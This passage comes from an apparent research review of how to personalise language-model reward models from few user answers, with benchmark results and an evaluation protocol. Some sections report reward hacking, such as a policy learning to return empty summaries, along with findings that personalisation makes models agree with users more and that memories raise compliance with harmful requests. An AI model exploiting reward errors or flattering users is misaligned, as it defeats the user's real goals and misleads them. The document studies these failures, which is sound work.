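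Grog, an aggressive barbarian character, had no option that really suited him in many situations, and the actions he chose scored only 2.87 out of 5 for fit. *FaST* used the features to learn from the pattern of his choices and wrote actions that scored 3.30. But the policy can only learn from responses it already writes occasionally, so if a user's taste is far from the base model's usual output, responses that suit it may never appear among the candidates. The users were also simulated. None of the baselines learned from all users' answers together, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from personalisation and how much was general.

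### Starting from what similar users learned

An adapter trained on 20 answers has to learn what people generally like as well as what the individual user likes. Yang and colleagues' method, APO, reduces how much the adapter must learn from those answers. It learns a shared starting point for each group of similar users, then adapts it to each new user with that user's own examples.

Sharing updates can make the model worse for some users if they want opposite things, as when most users in a group want more caution and one wants more directness. APO therefore groups users by which objectives the model currently meets least well, given how much each user cares about them. Within a group, each user's device trains on its own data and sends only the updates to a server, which averages them. A final meta-learning stage makes the starting point easier to adapt in a few steps.

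The table gives the average score after adaptation with 20 examples. The score weights qualities such as helpfulness and honesty by each user's preferences.

| Model and data | Simple averaging of updates | APO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, Fed-ChatbotPA | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Qwen, UltraFeedback | 0.61 | 0.67 |

The untrained Qwen model scored 0.37 on UltraFeedback, so simple averaging accounts for 0.24 of APO's 0.30 improvement. Most of the benefit comes from having any shared starting point. The grouping method matters less. In a separate test, replacing it with ordinary clustering of users' stated preferences lowered the Llama score on UltraFeedback from 0.72 to 0.70.

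The theory behind APO splits the remaining error into two parts. The error from the starting point shrinks by a constant factor with every training step, while the noise from having few examples shrinks only if each step uses more examples. The proof assumes fresh examples at every step, but a user with 20 answers would soon run out.

APO also assumes that users state how much they care about each objective, so it does not have to infer this from the 20 examples. A reward model scored the results, and no people took part. With 40-megabyte adapters and 200 rounds, each participating device would upload 8 gigabytes of updates, so this approach suits organisations or willing volunteers better than people on mobile connections.

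### When the policy exploits the reward

A reward fitted on a few answers contains errors, and optimising against it favours responses that those errors overrate. Suppose a user has no preference about length, but by chance their answers give length a weight of 0.3. If length and true quality vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, best-of-16 picks responses that are half a standard deviation too long. A policy trained on the same reward with a penalty of β = 0.1 writes responses that are three standard deviations too long. The shift is six times as large because training can move the policy far beyond what it usually writes.

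In their work on P-DPO, Li and colleagues simulated annotators who always chose the shorter of two summaries, and the policy learned to give them empty responses. The researchers count this as a success because an empty response is the best one under the simulated preference, but a real person who prefers shorter summaries still wants a summary.

Selecting from several candidate responses can also fail. In an experiment from *Test-Time Personalization* (2026), a personalised reward model that used only the last token's internal state chose worse responses as the number of candidates grew, while a version that combined information from all tokens kept improving. Such errors will probably persist for a while, because the best model tested in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), Gemini-3-Flash, was less than 76% accurate in every domain at identifying the response that suited the user.

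A developer can limit the damage by keeping the penalty strong and N small while a user has given few answers. Another safeguard is to account for uncertainty in the weights. If d lists the differences in base-function scores between a candidate and the default response, the system can rank candidates by

ŵ · d − √(dᵀH⁻¹d)

which subtracts the uncertainty that PReF uses to choose its questions. In the earlier example, the variance was 0.48 for the brevity weight and 1.67 for the formality weight. If both weights are estimated at 1, a response that is one unit briefer than the default scores 1 − 0.69 = 0.31 and replaces it. One that is a unit more formal scores 1 − 1.29 = −0.29, so the user keeps getting the default until more answers confirm the taste for formality.

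## Checking whether a cheap method personalises at all

A method can need few answers and little computation and still give every user much the same text. Four checks can reveal this: whether users disagree enough to need personalisation, whether the method predicts new users' choices better than a global reward model, whether the text it generates is better, and whether the model has become less safe or less capable. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least effort, because a method that fails an early check does not need the later ones.

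### Room for personalisation

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines the room for personalisation as the gap between a global reward model's accuracy and the user's own consistency, which is how often a user makes the same choice when shown the same pair of responses again. If users repeat 75% of their choices and the global model predicts 65% of choices correctly, personalising can add about ten percentage points.

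Few datasets measure how consistently people judge responses, because this requires asking them the same question twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They kept to 74% of the choices they had called "much better" but only 59% of those they had called "slightly better". The 20 graduate students in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) were also often inconsistent when they compared complex, high-quality responses.

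The rate at which a user repeats the same choice is only a lower bound on the accuracy a model could reach. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each answer has an independent 20% chance of being wrong. Two answers to the same question then agree 68% of the time, but a model that knew the user's settled preference would be right 80% of the time. If the user is instead firm on 36% of the questions and tosses a coin on the rest, the answers still agree 68% of the time, but no model can do better than 68%. A measured consistency of 68% therefore means that the best possible accuracy is between 68% and 80%. The measurement also needs enough repeated comparisons, since 75 leave a margin of error of about 11 points and 500 would reduce it to about four.

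The global model's accuracy can mislead too, because a low figure may only mean that the model is badly trained, not that users disagree. Dong and colleagues' three datasets show the difference. P-SOUPS has six simulated users with opposite preferences for expertise, level of detail and style. In their version of PersonalLLM, eight existing reward models simulate the users. For TL;DR, they used the real choices of the five most active annotators. The table shows how often a majority vote matches each user's choice, and how accurate three kinds of reward model are when trained on the largest training set.

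| | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which any users disagree | 100% | 87% | 49% |
| Majority vote matches the user | 51–59% | 33–93% | 81–87% |
| Global reward model | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| Separate reward model for each user | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| Shared model with a learned vector for each user | 86% | 88% | 68% |

The best personalised model beat the global one by 37 points on P-SOUPS, 14 on PersonalLLM and four on TL;DR, so the gains were larger where users disagreed more. If TL;DR's annotators were 90% consistent, which Dong and colleagues consider about the most one can expect of people, the global model would fall 26 points short of that ceiling. A majority vote matches each annotator at least 81% of the time, so most of the 26 points come from preferences that nearly everyone shares and the global model failed to learn. The 81% is somewhat inflated, because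 each annotator's own choice counts towards the majority. When several people have judged the same pairs, a developer should measure the room for personalisation upwards from the accuracy of the other users' majority vote. Better general training could close the gap between the global model and that vote without asking new users for their preferences.

### Predicting the choices of new users

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods, including two that did not personalise, mostly using a language model with 7 billion parameters. Training a separate reward model for each user was a strong baseline, and adding what users have in common improved it by two to six points. But sharing did not always reduce the data needed. With only 1,000 training comparisons on P-SOUPS, separate models reached 74% and the shared model 55%. When users want opposite things, a shared model apparently needs many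 comparisons to distinguish them.

The study's best evidence for sample efficiency comes from new users on PersonalLLM. GPO, which processes a user's examples with a small transformer, predicted 83% of choices with 30 answers from each new user and 85% with 100. This matched separate reward models trained on the full data. The global model scored 74%, and using the reward model of the most similar existing user scored within a point of that. Fine-tuning the global model on the new user's answers lowered its accuracy to between 71% and 73%.

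Average accuracy can hide how accurate a method is for individual users. The next table gives results for three of the eight original PersonalLLM users. User 8 is the one whose choices usually go against the majority.

| Method | User 2 | User 7 | User 8 | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global reward model | 82% | 58% | 35% | 72% |
| GPO | 46% | 49% | 81% | 72% |
| Separate reward models | 80% | 73% | 71% | 81% |
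| Shared model with user vectors | 83% | 88% | 57% | 84% |

GPO and the global model had the same average accuracy, but GPO was far more accurate for user 8 and far less accurate for user 2. Separate models produced their largest gain, 36 points, for user 8. The shared model with user vectors had the best average but still predicted user 8 poorly. VPL, which infers a user vector from examples, had the same accuracy as the global model for each of the eight users. Unless this is a copying error, its user vectors had no effect.

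Results on real conversations are less favourable. Rezk and colleagues trained seven personalised reward models and a global one on PRISM, then tested them on 139 new users with an average of 14.5 preferences each. The global model predicted 77.9% of choices and the personalised ones between 52.8% and 74.3%, but these figures use only one test comparison per user, so their margin of error is about seven points. On all the test comparisons, the global model scored 64.5%, slightly ahead of the best personalised methods, PReF (62.7%) and PAL (62.5%). The global model's fall from 77.9% to 64.5% is larger than chance would normally produce, so the single comparisons were probably easier than average.

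PReF was at a disadvantage in this test because it needs overlap between users, which PRISM lacks. Rezk and colleagues also changed how PReF sets its starting values so that it could score single responses. This is a fair test of PReF on the data a developer is likely to have, but its result does not contradict the original result on data with more overlap.

Eldagla and colleagues tested more directly whether a fitted reward function is personal by scoring each user's held-out comparisons with a function fitted to a different, randomly chosen user. For simulated users with planted differences, the user's own function was 40 percentage points more accurate than the other user's. On PRISM and Community Alignment, the difference was about zero. The method did find a preference planted in the PRISM data, which raised its accuracy from 54% to 83%. For new Community Alignment users who gave 5,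 10, 25 or 50 answers, fitted weights never did better than the population's weights.

The swap is a useful check because it changes only whose preferences the model uses, whereas a comparison with a global model can also reflect differences in size, training or tuning. Kang calls the empirical case for personalised methods mixed, which is reasonable if one counts published results. The case is weak if one counts only tests that use real people's choices and a well-trained global baseline, although there are some gains on TL;DR.

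### A benchmark that isolates individual criteria

*Personalized RewardBench* tries to remove general quality from the comparison. Its 2,830 questions come from people whose individual criteria for a good answer were recorded. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response that follows those criteria and one that avoids them. Gemini-3-Flash was also the most accurate reward model tested, at under 76%. When it was given the user's criteria, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%.

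Most of the reward models received no information about the user, so this large gap does not show that they fail to use such information. They could only predict which response would be better for any user. That was often enough, since human raters also gave the rejected responses lower marks for general quality. On helpfulness, the rejected responses averaged 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, while the preferred ones averaged 4.9 to 5.0. A simple classifier that used only style was right up to 65% of the time.

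Adding the user's history to the prompt of a standard reward model lowered its accuracy. Accuracy recovered, and often exceeded its original level, when a second model first turned the history into a list of likely criteria. This suggests that inferring a person's criteria is the hard part, and applying them is easy. But each user in the benchmark asks only one question, so it cannot measure how quickly a method learns from a user's comparisons. The tested models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may infer more from a history.

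### From ranking responses to writing them

A reward model that predicts a user's choices well may still not improve the generated text. Rezk and colleagues tested this with reward-guided decoding. They measured policy accuracy, which is how often the combined score from policy and reward is higher for the response the user preferred.

They compared how methods rank by reward accuracy and by policy accuracy, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. τ was between 0.08 and 0.31 on TL;DR and between 0.17 and 0.29 on PRISM. With a τ of 0.08, the method with the better reward accuracy also has the better policy accuracy in 54% of pairs, and with 0.31 in about 66%. The rankings cover only eight methods, so a τ of 0.3 would often arise by chance even if they were unrelated. A moderate relationship is still possible, but a developer could not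 rely on reward accuracy to choose a method.

LoRe worked well on TL;DR. Its reward model correctly predicted 82.6% of choices, and its policy accuracy was about 81% for all three policy sizes, compared with 62% to 65% for the policy alone and about 60% with the global reward model. Reward guidance can therefore make a policy's scores reflect individual preferences. However, the conditions were favourable, because new users gave 100 answers each and Rezk and colleagues describe the tastes in this data as simple and binary.

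Policy accuracy is still measured on existing responses. To test new text, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP, in which a model reads the abstract of a research paper and writes a title. The test compares this title with the one the researcher chose, using ROUGE-1, which measures the overlap in single words on a scale from 0 to 100. The in-context method retrieved eight of the researcher's earlier examples and put them in the prompt.

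| Method | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy | 3B policy | 7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 40.3 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| Guided by the global reward model | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| Guided by LoRe | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| Retrieved examples in the prompt | 40.0 | 44.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 |

None of the usual measures predicted the quality of the titles. LoRe's reward accuracy was 19 points lower than the global model's, but its titles scored the same as those guided by the global model. Retrieved examples produced higher-scoring titles than either method with the two larger policies. Another version of the global model had the highest policy accuracy at 7 billion parameters, 78.4%, but its titles scored 38.9, well below those of the unguided policy.

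Some earlier work reported success because it used the same reward model to guide the text and then to score it. Rezk and colleagues repeated this procedure to show the problem. Measured by its own scores, the global reward model improved 99.9% of titles, and GenARM, which scores individual tokens, improved up to 100%. The highest figure for a personalised model was 97.0%, from a version of LoRe that alternates between training the weights and the base functions. With the 7-billion-parameter policy, this version had a win rate of 96.3% by its own scores, but its titles scored 41.1 on ROUGE-1, more than four points below those of the unguided policy. A reward model's scores cannot reveal its own errors, so its score for text that it selected is almost no evidence of whether a user would like that text.

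### How far the negative results reach

Pref-LaMP is a weak test of individual taste. Each comparison pairs a paper's real title with the title of a similar paper, so the choice depends mainly on which title fits the abstract. Readers would mostly agree on that, which left little for personal weights to add. Word overlap is also a poor measure of quality because it misses good titles that use different words. The experiment supports the claim that accurate ranking does not guarantee better text, but it cannot show that personal rewards fail where tastes differ.

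The success of in-context examples needs the same scrutiny. A researcher's earlier titles may teach the model that researcher's style, or just what academic titles look like. The experiment did not include examples from a different researcher, which would have separated the two explanations. In-context learning also did badly at predicting choices in Dong and colleagues' study, where a 7-billion-parameter model with three retrieved examples was right about half the time on all three datasets. It is still an essential baseline, because it takes so little computation and data to try and may be much better at writing than at ranking, as it was in the *FaST* tests.

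The policies had at most 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Larger policies would probably strengthen the case for putting examples in the prompt, because the advantage of doing so grew with policy size. However, the reward models used on PRISM and Pref-LaMP had only 0.5 billion parameters, and better ones might guide the text more usefully.

*Test-Time Personalization*, a later paper, partly answers Rezk and colleagues. It uses the same source of research titles, along with headlines, abstracts, reviews and posts. A 4-billion-parameter language model writes up to 30 candidates, and a reward model picks one. On research titles, a global reward model did no better than random selection. For 46% of the abstracts, it gave the worse candidates higher scores. On product reviews, reward models for individual users did worse than the global one, because for a quarter of the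 users they gave nearly the same score to every candidate.

In their paper, Zhang and He addressed both failures by having each user's reward model predict a variance as well as a score. Training examples with a high predicted variance have less influence, so inconsistent examples do less damage. With 30 candidates, the new model achieved 51% to 84% of the improvement a perfect selector would have made, depending on the task. Personal rewards can therefore improve generated text. But this was not a low-computation method that needed only a few comparisons, since each user had their own adapter and the tests used the 20 or 30 people with the longest histories. The model also learned from word overlap with what each user had written, which was the main measure of success too.

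*Personalized RewardBench* also tested whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts the quality of text generated using that model. The benchmark's ranking of six reward models had a correlation of 0.26 with their ranking in best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 with their ranking after reinforcement learning, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Two older benchmarks predicted these rankings less well, but six models are too few for a firm conclusion. The reward model that came last on *Personalized RewardBench* was second best at improving the text under both methods.

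The most direct test is to ask users about responses written for them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, where one answer used stored facts and preferences about them and the other did not. With ordinary instructions, participants preferred the personalised answer 38.7% of the time and the other 41.9%, and the rest were ties. When the instructions encouraged the model to personalise as much as possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. These results show that visible personalisation can make an answer worse, but they do not describe typical use, because the researchers selected pairs in which the memories made a large difference.

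Automated judges chose the personalised answer more often than participants did. On the comparisons where participants had a clear preference, they chose it 45% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT-5.2 and 81% for a standard reward model that also received the memories. Much of the evidence for personalised methods comes from language models acting as judges, and this bias would inflate the methods' win rates.

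### Losses in safety and reasoning

Fitting a model to individual tastes can damage abilities that every user needs. Dong and colleagues report declines of up to 20% in safety and reasoning on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model recognises the safer or more correct of two responses. Before fine-tuning, their model scored 92% on safety and 84% on reasoning. The table gives the average scores afterwards.

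| Training data | Global: safety | Global: reasoning | Separate models: safety | Separate models: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 70% | 58% | 82% | 77% |
| PersonalLLM | 83% | 75% | 88% | 83% |
| TL;DR | 87% | 83% | 93% | 84% |

The loss that Dong and colleagues call a "personalization tax" was larger in every case for the global model, which learned from the same data without personalising. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from fine-tuning on narrow or contradictory comparisons. To measure the effect of personalisation itself, a developer has to compare the personalised model with both the original model and a global model trained on the same data.

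Methods that leave the weights unchanged can also cause harm. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 13 models and found that personalisation, mainly through user profiles, made them bring up irrelevant personal details, give less varied responses and agree with the user more. It could also lower accuracy on standard benchmarks. Having the models review their own responses removed superficial mentions of the profile but not the deeper effects.

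*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that assistants with harmless memories of a user complied with more harmful requests in most categories than assistants with no memory. Systems that retrieved detailed past episodes became less safe than those that stored abstract summaries. *CASTLE* (2026) found the opposite effect in education, where giving models a profile of the student raised their average safety scores. The two results are compatible because a profile can help a model recognise that a student needs more care, but it can also make a harmful request look legitimate. A safety test should therefore include both kinds of case.

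### Why a few answers can look sufficient

Simulated users often have exactly the kind of preferences that a method assumes. For example, the original PersonalLLM users, on whom LoRe did so well, have preferences that are weighted sums of reward models. A method with ten suitable base functions could represent every one of these users perfectly and would only have to estimate the weights. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025) state in *PersonalLLM* that they do not claim to depict human behaviour faithfully.

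Simulation can also make users too similar. Zollo and colleagues compared their weighted-sum users with another common kind, in which a model chooses responses on behalf of a described person. Among the described people, a single response won a majority of the votes on about 90% of prompts, compared with about half among the weighted-sum users. Personalisation therefore has little room to help the described people and much more to help the weighted-sum users, so a developer's choice of simulation can strongly affect the result.

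A perfectly consistent simulated user gives more information per answer than a real person does. An answer that is right 80% of the time carries at most 0.28 bits instead of one bit, so a method that needs 20 answers from a simulated user might need about 72 from a person. Developers can correct for this by flipping simulated answers at the rate they measure in a repeat test.

Inconsistent test answers have the opposite effect, because they make real differences between methods look smaller. If 80% of the test answers match the users' settled preferences, a model that predicts those preferences correctly a fraction *a* of the time has a measured accuracy of 0.2 + 0.6*a*. A true advantage of ten points then looks like six. This may explain part of the disappointing result on PRISM, and it is a reason to use more test comparisons before concluding that a method adds nothing.

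Leaving out a baseline makes the user's answers look more helpful than they are. Kirk and colleagues would have attributed a gain of 5.8 points to personalisation, instead of 1.5, if they had not compared against a model fine-tuned on everyone's ratings.

### A minimal protocol

The basic result should be a curve of accuracy against the number of answers per user. To plot it, the developer repeats the validation on new users described earlier with 0, 5, 10, 20 and 50 answers from each, using the same held-out comparisons every time. Personalising starts to help at the number of answers where the curve rises above the global model's accuracy. That number was below 30 for GPO with simulated users, while Eldagla and colleagues' method did not beat the global model on Community Alignment with up to 50 answers.

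The global baseline should use the same language model, training data and tuning effort as the personalised method, and the same amount of computation for each response. If the personalised method picks the best of 16 candidates, the global reward model should pick from the same 16. The in-context baseline's prompt should contain the same answers from each user that the personalised method uses. For all of these methods, the developer should record the total computation, including shared training, fitting each user, and the extra work for each response.

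Results for individual users should include the share of users for whom the method does worse than the global model. With 20 test comparisons per user, each user's accuracy has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so grouping users is safer, for example by how often they disagree with the majority. The safety test runs the same harmful requests, factual questions and reasoning problems with and without each user's data, and includes users with unusual tastes.

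Finally, people should judge text written for them without knowing which system produced it. Four comparisons with the personalised response cover the main explanations.

| Compared with | What a win for the personalised response would mean |
|---|---|
| The original model | The whole system helps, for whatever reason |
| The global reward model's choice | Data about individuals adds something |
| A response fitted to another user | The benefit depends on this user's own preferences |
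| The same answers placed in the prompt | The method is better than the simplest alternative |

If the true win rate is 55%, an 80% chance of distinguishing it from 50% requires about 780 judgements per comparison. A hundred people could supply these by each giving 20 answers for fitting and then judging eight pairs for each of the four comparisons. Each person would make 52 judgements, taking 26 minutes at 30 seconds each, and the total cost would be about £390 at the PRISM rate of pay. Judgements by the same person tend to resemble each other, so a careful study might need twice as many people. That would raise the cost to about £780, still far less than the £20,000 assumed earlier for shared training.
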